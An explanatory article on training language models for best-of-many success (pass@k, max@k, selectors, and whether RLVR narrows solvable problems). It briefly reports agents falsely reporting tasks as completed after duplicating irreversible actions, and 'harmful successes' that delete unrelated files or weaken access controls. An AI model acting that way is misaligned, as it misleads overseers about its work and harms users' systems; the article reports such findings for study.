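# Risk-seeking objectives: training a model when only the best of many samples counts

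## Average reward and best-of-many reward

A risk-seeking objective trains a machine-learning model with extra weight on the highest rewards among its outputs, even if the average reward falls. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it produces, is usually used to maximize the average reward. That goal suits a chatbot that answers each question once, but it is less suitable for a system that writes 200 candidate programs, tests them all and keeps one that passes, because the only drawback of the 199 discarded programs is the computing time they use.

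The mismatch between training for the average sample and judging by the best one predates today's reasoning models. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, trained a neural network to propose formulas that fit a dataset, and cared only about the best formula of the whole run. They called this mismatch the "expectation problem" and addressed it with a "risk-seeking policy gradient" that learns only from the top fraction of samples. The same issue arose when researchers measured how well language models write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts and the unit tests picked out a working one. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, later trained language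 models directly for success over several attempts.

### How a model learns from rewards

A prompt, x, is the question or task that a user gives the model. The model assigns a probability to every possible output, and each run draws one, so replies to the same prompt can differ. The policy, π(y | x), is this probability distribution over outputs y for a given prompt, and a sample is one output drawn from it.

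A reward R(x, y) is a number that scores a sample. Petersen and colleagues used a graded reward, one that can take many values. Theirs was 1/(1 + error), where the error measures how badly a formula misses the data, so a perfect fit earns 1 and a worse fit earns less. In mathematics and programming, the reward is often binary. A verifier, a program that checks the output, returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits RLVR as the main driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

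Mean-reward training maximises the average reward of single samples:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and E for the average over prompts and over the samples that the policy draws. The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a test suite: a verifier gives a verdict and no hint of which change to the weights would have improved it. The policy gradient gets round this by adjusting the probabilities of samples that the policy has already drawn:

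∇J(θ) = E[(R(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make sample y more likely. The bracket sets how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards. The term b(x) is the baseline, a reference value for the prompt, and the difference R(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a measure of how good an output is relative to the average. Suppose a policy solves a prompt a quarter of the time and the baseline is 0.25. A correct sample then has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the sample leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It is used to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, which is severe when the estimate uses only a few samples. A natural choice is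 the policy's expected reward on the prompt, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) presents as the baseline that leaves the least noise.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO draws a group of samples for each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. A sample's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

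### Scores for one attempt and for many

Let p be the success probability, the chance that one sample from the policy solves a given prompt. Pass@1 on that prompt is simply p. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average of this over its prompts. (Chen and colleagues supplied the standard unbiased way to estimate it from a limited batch of samples.)

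Pass@k can be high even when p is small, if k is large enough. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the example of a prompt that a model solves once in a hundred attempts. In 256 attempts, the model solves it at least once with probability 0.92. If p drops to one in ten thousand, that probability drops to 0.025. The change lowers pass@1 by less than one percentage point but pass@256 by almost ninety. When successes are this rare, pass@k is roughly k times p, an approximation that *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses for rarely solved problems.

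Max@k is the counterpart of pass@k for graded rewards. It is the expected highest reward among k samples. When every reward is 0 or 1, the highest reward is 1 exactly when at least one sample is correct, so max@k equals pass@k.

Papers sometimes use "best-of-n" as another name for pass@k. In the stricter sense, it is a procedure: draw n samples and return the one that a selector scores highest. The selector might be the verifier, a learned reward model, or a cruder signal such as the model's own confidence. Pass@k assumes that a correct sample will be recognised if there is one. Best-of-n has to rely on its selector, which can miss a correct sample, so its success rate is at most pass@n. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between the two rates the "generation-verification gap".

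The loss from an imperfect selector can be large. When Chen and colleagues took away the unit tests and returned whichever of the 100 programs Codex-S had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, the share of solved problems fell from 77.5% to 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, varied the verifier's error rate over a fixed pool of 32 samples for each of 512 grade-school maths questions. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. With a perfect verifier, best-of-32 reached 77.2%, which is the pool's pass@32. With one verdict in ten flipped at random it reached 53.1%, with three in ten 28.7%, and with half of them 21.1%, about the same as picking at random. Simple majority voting among the 32 answers, which uses no verifier, got 45.5%. The steep early loss makes sense for hard questions. If only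 one sample in 32 is correct, a verifier with a 10% error rate will on average also mark about three wrong samples as correct, and the selector cannot tell them from the right one.

### A sure thing and a gamble

Take one prompt with a graded reward between 0 and 1, and two policies. Policy A always scores 0.6. Policy B scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The expected best score among k samples is 0.6 for A whatever k is, and 1 − 0.9^k for B:

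| Samples drawn (k) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A's average reward is six times B's, so mean-reward training favors A. But B is the better policy for a user who keeps the best of 20 samples, and it overtakes A at nine. An objective that ranks B above A's safe 0.6 is "risk-seeking" in the ordinary sense, because it favors a gamble with poor average returns. The gamble is reasonable here because the user discards the failed samples.

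The riskiest policy does not always have the highest best-of-many reward. A mixture that plays A's safe answer on each sample with probability 0.1 and B's gamble otherwise has an average reward of only 0.15, but its expected best of 20 is 0.93, higher than either A or B achieves alone. The occasional safe answer raises the score in runs where every gamble fails. One safe answer per run is enough, because best-of-many scoring judges the samples as a set and a second copy adds nothing.

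Walder and Karkhanis show the same effect in a continuous toy problem. Their policy draws a number from a bell curve of fixed width and learns only where to centre it. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1, so it is highest at 1 and drops to zero just past it. With k = 1, the best centre is well below 1. As k grows, the best centre moves closer to 1 and more of the samples exceed 1, because a single sample just below 1 is enough for a high best-of-k reward.

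### What changes when answers are only right or wrong

*RSPO* (Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization, 2025) applies the label "risk-seeking" to training on pass@k as well as on max@k. The label needs some care for pass@k, because a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 cannot return 0.6, so the choice between A and B cannot arise. On a single prompt, the success probability p then determines the whole distribution of rewards, including the average, which is p itself, the spread, and the expected best of any number of samples. Two policies with the same average reward on the prompt therefore have the same pass@k for every k. This does not hold for graded rewards. A policy that always scores 0.1 has the same average as B, but its best of 20 is still 0.1.

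On a single prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample is correct. This rises whenever p rises, so the policy that is best for pass@k is also best for pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of gradients. For any fixed prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a number that is never negative. A model that knows a hundred different correct proofs of a theorem therefore scores the same as a model that knows only one, if both produce a correct proof equally often.

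The two objectives differ in how much each prompt counts. Suppose policy C solves one prompt with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, while policy D solves each with probability 0.4. C has the higher pass@1, 0.50 to 0.40, but D has the higher pass@10, 0.99 to 0.83, because C's ten attempts at its strong prompt are mostly unnecessary and all ten attempts at its weak prompt still fail about a third of the time.

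This is because pass@k is strictly concave in p for k of 2 or more, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. At k = 10, raising p from 0.01 to 0.11 lifts pass@10 from 0.10 to 0.69. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than 0.001, since, as *RSPO* points out, a policy with p = 0.5 fails all ten attempts less than once in a thousand. Training on pass@k therefore favours spreading success across prompts over perfecting it on a few. Economists would call a concave objective risk-averse, which makes "risk-seeking" a slightly odd name. The name fits variation among the rewards on one prompt, which can raise max@k, but variation in p between prompts, for a given average p, always lowers average pass@k.

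In Hou's data, the average success probability across 512 questions was 0.209. If every question had that probability, pass@32 would be above 0.999. The measured value was 0.77, because some questions were easy for the model and others nearly impossible. Putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into the pass@k formula will therefore overstate what repeated sampling can do, and Barakat and colleagues note that the result is only an upper bound.

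Sampling temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities without retraining it. For one of their smaller code models, Chen and colleagues found the best temperature to be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They suggest that the more varied samples at higher temperatures help. Since pass@100 on each problem depends only on p, the variety can help only by raising p on some problems, presumably hard ones, while lowering it on others where the model succeeds often enough that pass@100 stays high.

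Pass@1 and pass@k belong to a larger family of objectives. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, several popular algorithms each maximise the average over prompts of some function h(p), where p is the policy's probability of solving the prompt. The choice of advantage determines h. Plain policy-gradient training without a baseline has h(p) = p, which is pass@1. For GRPO, h(p) is close to arcsin(√p). That curve is steep at both ends, so dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solves. GRPO, the usual stand-in for mean-reward training, therefore already differs slightly from maximising the plain average, while pass@k gives extra weight only to hard prompts.

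## Deciding whether only the best sample will count

Pass@k and max@k score a batch of samples by its best member. Only some people use models this way, so before choosing a risk-seeking objective, a developer has to find out how many samples the system will draw for each prompt, whether anything can pick out the best one, what expense or harm the rejected ones cause, and whether users will sometimes have to rely on a single answer.

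### Uses that fit and uses that do not

Formal proof is the clearest case in which only the best sample counts. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and a proof that passes is just as useful after a thousand failed attempts. Symbolic regression, the formula search of Petersen and colleagues, is similar, since the scientist needs only one good formula. When the aim is faster code, the developer can run tests to reject candidates that give wrong output, then time the rest to rank them. The slow candidates do no harm, but timings vary from run to run, so the developer should time the winner again.

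Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measure success by the highest reward achieved on a problem. They work on problems where a program can score every attempt, such as packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. In their view, raising the average reward without raising the maximum does not advance discovery.

A much larger search of this kind took place in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company assigned groups of AI agents to several famous open problems. One was whether the equations of fluid flow can produce speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI gave some groups the versions of the problem that require a proof of smoothness and others the versions that require a disproof. A group of roughly 10,000 agents reached a disproof after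 about 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of words), and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Every condition for best-of-many use held here. OpenAI could pay for the attempts, Lean could verify a success, the agents worked under monitoring and in isolation, and nobody was waiting for a quick reply. But the pass@k formula does not give the agents' chances of success, because they were not 10,000 independent samples. They exchanged messages within their groups, and OpenAI collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them on. OpenAI's post does not give the model's training objective, so the episode is a good example of the use that risk-seeking objectives are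 meant for, but not evidence that they work.

Training for the best of many samples doesn't suit ordinary chat, where the user sees the only reply drawn. It suits medical advice even less, because no program can score ten answers to a patient's question and the patient can't safely try all ten. Agents that act on live systems, for example by sending emails or changing a company's database, affect other people before anyone has compared the attempts, and rejecting an attempt afterwards doesn't unsend its emails.

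### The number of samples

Barakat and colleagues argue that if a system will make k attempts at each prompt, training should optimise success over k attempts. This k has to be the number of samples that users will draw. A developer who trains for twenty samples would prefer the earlier policy B, the gamble, to the safe policy A. If users then draw only five, they get an expected best score of 0.41 instead of the 0.60 that A would give them.

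With a good checker, allowing many samples need not take much compute, because the system can stop at the first success. At a success probability of 0.25, that takes four attempts on average. Without a checker, only a small number of samples is useful. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that a majority vote settles within a few dozen samples, after which further samples use more compute for little benefit. A system that can recognise a correct answer, however, keeps gaining from more attempts on any problem that the model can solve at all.

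Even a handful of attempts can improve a strong model's score. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, going from one attempt to five raises the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20.9, according to leaderboard figures in Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. These gains are in pass@k, which assumes a perfect selector.

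### What an imperfect selector delivers

Suppose that a batch of samples contains a correct one with probability 0.9, and that in those cases the selector chooses a correct one 60% of the time. The delivered accuracy is

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

A policy that is right 55% of the time on its first attempt does slightly better and needs no selector. If training raised the 0.9 to 1.0, delivered accuracy would reach at most 0.60. Improving the selector from 60% to 80% instead would raise delivered accuracy to 0.72.

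Even the 0.60 is probably too optimistic, because the extra successes from pass@k training come on hard prompts, where correct samples are rare. If training raises the success probability on a prompt from 0.001 to 0.02, pass@128 rises from 0.12 to 0.92. But a batch of 128 samples will contain only two or three correct ones on average, and a majority vote will still choose a wrong answer if one is more common, so the user may see no improvement.

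Bay and Yearick explain this limit on voting. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Where that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more reliably wrong, even as pass@k climbs towards 1. They examined a set of 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems from a small older model, Llama-3.2-1B. A correct answer was present for 88% of the problems, but the vote returned it for only 45%, and it had almost stopped improving by 64 samples. (A single answer was right about 27% of the time, so the vote was still worth having.)

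A model can also grade its own answers. Buvanesh and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem in maths, coding and puzzle benchmarks from two open-weight models, and had each model grade its answers in random groups of four. With repeated grading, the accuracy of the chosen answer levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. A larger model does not obviously close this gap. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, the chosen answer was still about 9 points below pass@8.

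The gap to pass@k can widen as the batch grows. *V1* (2026) introduced a method in which the model compares its answers in pairs. On hard coding problems, this raised the accuracy of one of the same open models from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9%. But when Buvanesh and colleagues ran the method with the same model and benchmark, its accuracy was roughly 5 points below pass@k at 8 samples and 11 points below at 128.

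Grading the answers more times removes only part of the error. Buvanesh and colleagues separate random fluctuation between gradings, which averaging reduces, from cases where the model consistently prefers a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of grading, the consistent mistakes made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. One maths problem in their data was to find the smallest product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. Forty-five of the 128 answers were correct, but 67 gave the same wrong value, 576, which follows from the unwarranted assumption that all three numbers exceed 1. When the model graded one of these wrong answers alone, it gave a rating of 10 in 19 of 20 gradings. When it graded the same solution alongside other answers, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 gradings.

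A stronger judge can improve selection. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B's self-grading with grades from the larger GPT-OSS-20B raised the accuracy of the selected answer on coding problems from 57.0% to 71.6%. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that on long agent tasks, GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did worse than the models judging themselves. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by about half, but the selection methods lagged behind. The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence against outside judges, because the paper's measure of self-judgment counts only how often a model approves its own correct attempts, and a judge that approved everything would score perfectly.

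For software repair, the choice of selector makes a large difference. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model solves 55.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, in one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts with the paper's own verifier raises this to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reach only 59.4% and 59.6%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that selecting from as many as 32 attempts adds 4.5 points for its largest model, which still leaves it well below pass@k. The gain from selection also depends on the task. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), selection among three attempts recovers about 70% of the possible gain on a set of web-research questions, but adds only 1.1 to 2.4 points on three software-repair benchmarks.

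With a selector like these, the developer should judge a new training objective by the accuracy of the answers the whole system returns, rather than by pass@k. The developer should compare that accuracy before and after training, using the number of samples the system will draw in use.

### Damage from discarded attempts

The chance of at least one damaging action in k attempts follows the same formula as pass@k. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of doing damage, then over 64 attempts the chance is

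1 − (1 − 0.005)^64 ≈ 0.27

so a risk of one in 200 has become more than one in four. Testing may give little warning. An agent with this failure rate gets through 20 test runs without any damage about nine times in ten, which bears out the point in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) that a single safe run is one draw from a distribution.

The 27% figure assumes that every task carries the same risk. If the model caused damage half the time on one task in a hundred and never on the others, the average rate would still be 0.5%, but 64 attempts per task would cause damage on only about 1% of tasks. A developer therefore needs to know how failures are spread across tasks as well as how common they are.

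Good estimates of the rate per attempt are scarce, but two studies measured what agents do after something goes wrong. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests whether agents repeat an action when a fault leaves its outcome unclear. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol produced duplicates in 20% of the episodes with a fault, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 23%. The agents were no more careful with actions they could not undo, such as emails, and in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate the agent reported the task as completed. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs of ten models. When a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the agent's recovery did lasting harm in an estimated 24.6% of cases. Both studies start from a fault, so their percentages are far higher than the risk of an average attempt.

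The winning attempt can also cause damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it a "harmful success" when an agent completes its task but also does something harmful, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. A selector that checks only whether the task is complete will accept such an attempt. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines incidents with coding agents, 31.1% of which involved data loss.

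Isolating the attempts removes most of the problem where it is possible. If each attempt runs on its own copy of a code repository, the developer can inspect the best one, apply its changes to the real repository and delete the other copies. The real repository is then exposed to the risk of only one attempt. Isolation works less well for emails and payments, because they reach a real recipient and discarding the attempt doesn't undo them.

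Where isolation is impossible, a risk-seeking objective also weakens the training signal against damage. Suppose a success earns 1, a harmless failure 0 and a damaging action −10. If 0.5% of samples cause damage instead of failing harmlessly, the average reward falls by 0.05, as much as if accuracy fell by five percentage points, so training on the mean reward discourages damage. The expected best of 64 samples hardly changes, even with a larger penalty, because any harmless sample outscores a damaging one.

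### When a single answer has to be good

Barakat and colleagues list three reasons why pass@1 often stays a hard requirement even when a system can retry. Many deployments have tight limits on time or cost, they may have a reliable verifier for only some prompts, and they often need a dependable single answer to fall back on. These reasons matter because training on pass@k can lower pass@1.

The choice can depend on what share of requests has a checker. In the earlier example, policy C was strong on one prompt and weak on another, while policy D was middling on both. C led by 10 points with a single attempt, and D led by about 17 points with ten. If users send both prompts equally often, D gives more correct answers overall only when at least about 37% of requests get ten attempts and a checker. Below that share, the developer should keep C or train a separate model for the requests that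 a program can check.

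## Measuring whether ordinary training has narrowed a model's solutions

Before replacing ordinary RLVR with a risk-seeking objective, a developer should check whether ordinary training has narrowed the model's solutions. The model may never solve some prompts that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved occasionally. It may also still solve a prompt but always use the same approach. Pass@k at large k measures the loss of solvable prompts. It ignores variety among correct samples, so a developer has to count distinct correct solutions to measure the loss of variety.

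Training can make a model's solutions less varied without reducing the number of problems it can solve. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR on six maths benchmarks. Pass@64 barely changed, from 75.4% to 76.0%, but the rate of distinct calculation sequences among the samples fell from 0.78 to 0.44.

### Problems lost at large k

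The usual evidence for lost problems is a pair of pass@k curves, one for the base model and one for the trained model. The trained model's curve is higher at k = 1. If the base model's curve rises above it at some larger k, that k is the crossover.

Yue and colleagues made this comparison well known. For maths, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came mainly from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Each model answered each problem 128 or 1,024 times. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with images.

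On every maths benchmark, the trained model led at small k and the base model overtook it within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped only slightly, so the sampling setting does not fully explain the loss.

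Other results in the same paper show much smaller effects. When Yue and colleagues trained the 7B model themselves with six different algorithms, pass@256 on held-out competition problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model. The loss became clear only as training went on. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. A developer who measures only the final model will miss this decline and may overlook a better earlier checkpoint.

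### Lucky guesses

Large k gives a model many chances to be right by accident. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the correct answer within 1,024 tries with probability 0.64. If base models guess more, lucky guesses could explain part of their lead at large k.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by sound reasoning or by luck. On the grade-school benchmark, they looked at the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, where lucky answers matter most. The base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems, and the base model solved 24 of them soundly at least once, compared with 23 for the trained model. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base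 model had at least one sound solution for five out of six (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four out of six. Programming offers a separate check, since code rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck, and the curves there had the same shape.

The numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that the base model's extra successes were mostly guesses. Wen and colleagues, whose position Yang summarises, still object to the metric. They argue that RLVR improves the reasoning itself, and they measure this with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (the working the model writes before its answer). The objection is fair for maths problems with short answers, but somebody has to grade the reasoning, and at large K even a grader that rarely errs is likely to accept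 at least one flawed solution. CoT-Pass@K is therefore most convincing with a very strict grader, or with hand checks on the prompts that decide the comparison.

### Telling a crossover from noise

A visible crossing of two curves can also be a statistical accident. Suppose that c of a prompt's n samples are correct. The standard estimate of its pass@k is the chance that k of those n samples, picked at random, include a correct one:

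1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With one correct sample in 128, the estimate is 0.5 at k = 64 and 1 at k = 128. With none it is 0 everywhere. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on whether a few hard prompts happened to yield a single success. Neighbouring points also reuse the same samples, so one unlucky batch can push down the whole end of the curve and look like a trend.

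Yang treats the crossover as a question about the difference between the two models on the same prompts:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

The test computes this difference for every prompt at every k. It then perturbs the average curve thousands of times by giving each prompt a random weight, the same at every k, and records how far the whole curve moves. It uses these movements to build a simultaneous confidence band, which is wide enough to contain the entire true curve with 95% confidence. Separate error bars at each k don't guarantee this. The test certifies a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

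Few published crossovers pass this test. Yang examined nine public RLVR models on 1,000 maths prompts, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves crossed visibly for six models, but only the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. No crossover survived the correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The 32B one trailed its base by 2.1 points at k = 128, and the band included zero. This makes the 9-point gap on Minerva a poor guess for other prompts, but does not refute it, because Minerva is a different benchmark.

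The token limit mattered as much as the statistics. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models tend to give rambling answers. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model behind a trained model called DeepScaleR-1.5B failed to finish 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. At 32,000 tokens, the rates fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. Raising the limit cut DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 from 19.1 points to 7.6, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the base model running out of tokens. On the same 1,000 prompts, raising the limit also changed the crossover result, from no crossover at 8,000 tokens to a visible but uncertified one at 16,000 and a certified one at 32,000.

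A tight token limit can also bias the comparison against the trained models. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off more answers from the trained models than from the base model, and the trained models had lower pass@k at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, they had higher pass@1 than the base model, and there was no certified crossover.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, allowed about 32,000 tokens, and drew 128 samples per problem from each model:

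| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Certified crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So crossovers occur in some cases but not all. Larger models may avoid them, but four models trained with different recipes are too few to separate the effect of size from that of recipe.

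Training may have caused a loss even when a crossover isn't certified. In Yang's simulations for ProRL at 16,000 tokens, a test with 1,000 prompts and 256 samples per prompt had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of about one point. Raising that chance to 80% would take 8,000 prompts.

### Prompts locked onto a wrong answer

The loss in the two 1.5B models came from a small set of prompts. In each case, there were 33 problems out of 1,060 that the base model solved at least once in 128 samples and the trained model never solved. Yang calls these prompts "locked". Each trained model also solved about a dozen problems that the base model never solved, and the difference between the two counts equals the deficit at k = 128.

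Removing the locked prompts turns the deficit into a small lead, but this reversal is guaranteed because removing every loss leaves only gains. A better comparison removes the 33 hardest problems that the base model solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The crossing remains after this removal, so difficulty alone does not explain the loss.

Some locked prompts are probably due to bad luck. If the true success probability is 1 in 128 both before and after training, the trained model will still miss all 128 attempts 37% of the time. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR missed 59% and ProRL missed 44%, not far above 37%. Luck can't plausibly explain other cases. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. In the 16,000-token run,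 13 of ProRL's 22 locked prompts stayed unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

On these prompts the trained model keeps repeating the same mistake. Over 99% of its answers ended normally with a final result, so it isn't running out of tokens or garbling its format, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. In the two 32,000-token runs, the most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of all attempts on the locked prompts, against 32% on prompts of similar difficulty that were not locked. About half the time it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. One problem has the answer 179/250, which requires correcting for regions that overlap. ProRL's working notes an overlap but then drops the correction, and 125 of its 128 attempts end in 89/125.

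Starting the model off correctly helps little. Yang had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct solution written by the base model. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. It did so 2.3% of the time when given 2,048 tokens, and 17.2% of the time when given 4,096, which is close to the whole solution.

Other hard prompts improved. Among the problems that the base model solved exactly once, those that the trained models still solved had a median success rate seven times higher than before. Two prompts that were equally hard for the base model can therefore have very different success rates after training. Pass@k at large k falls when a prompt's success rate drops to zero, but rises little when another prompt's rate improves. Average accuracy by difficulty level would hide these differences between prompts.

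### Controlled runs to 4,096 samples

Public models differ in their data, length of training and starting point. To remove those differences, Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Three of these used 4, 8 and 16 samples per prompt, and the other used a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. The fifth version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate reference solutions, on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had them.

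The evaluation used 3,000 new problems. Every model first answered each problem 256 times. On the 700 hardest, each model then made 4,096 fresh attempts.

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234 and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 at k = 4,096. The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests, because all four confidence bands at k = 4,096 include zero. Only the model trained with 8 samples per prompt has a certified crossover, with its first loss between k = 95 and k = 791. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and at k = 4,096 it led by 24 problems, with a confidence band that excluded zero.

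This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because reference solutions, unlike rewards, bring in information from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found a similar result when a 7B model was trained on written reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The trained model's pass@k curve lay above the base model's throughout.

The sizes of the gains and losses also matter when deciding whether to change the objective. The GRPO model with 8 samples per prompt gained 23 points at k = 1, about twice the supervised model's 12, and lost roughly half a point at k = 4,096. A user who draws fewer than about 200 samples is better off with GRPO than with the base model, so the crossover gives that user no reason to change the objective, although a better objective might still beat both models.

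Measuring up to 4,096 samples was worthwhile. Using only the 256-sample data, Yang's fitted model predicted that one GRPO version would be ahead at k = 4,096 and the supervised version behind, but the reverse happened. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts and one that it solves once in a hundred thousand will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

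### Evidence against a general loss

Some GRPO runs show no loss at any measured k. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised pass@1 on 1,506 maths problems from 19.2% to 42.6%, and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The trained model also led at every measured k in between, but its lead shrank with each increase in k, from 23 points to under 7. Measurement stopped at 32 samples, well before the crossings in Yang's controlled runs. The figures also come from a single training seed and a limit of 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off more of the base model's answers than the trained model's. The result shows that ordinary training can help a user who draws up to 32 samples, but not whether it helps one who draws more.

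The order and length of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, contend that long training across many kinds of task expands what a model can solve. Yang's certified crossover for ProRL counts against this on competition maths, though it provides little evidence about the other domains in ProRL's training. Training in successive stages has better support. Zhou and Li followed OLMo-3, an open 7B model, through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, then RLVR. Pass@64 after each stage was 78.1%, 78.4% and 82.8%, and the variety of the model's calculations barely changed. The final stage improved both single attempts and repeated sampling. But without a version that skipped the earlier stages, we can't tell how much the staging contributed.

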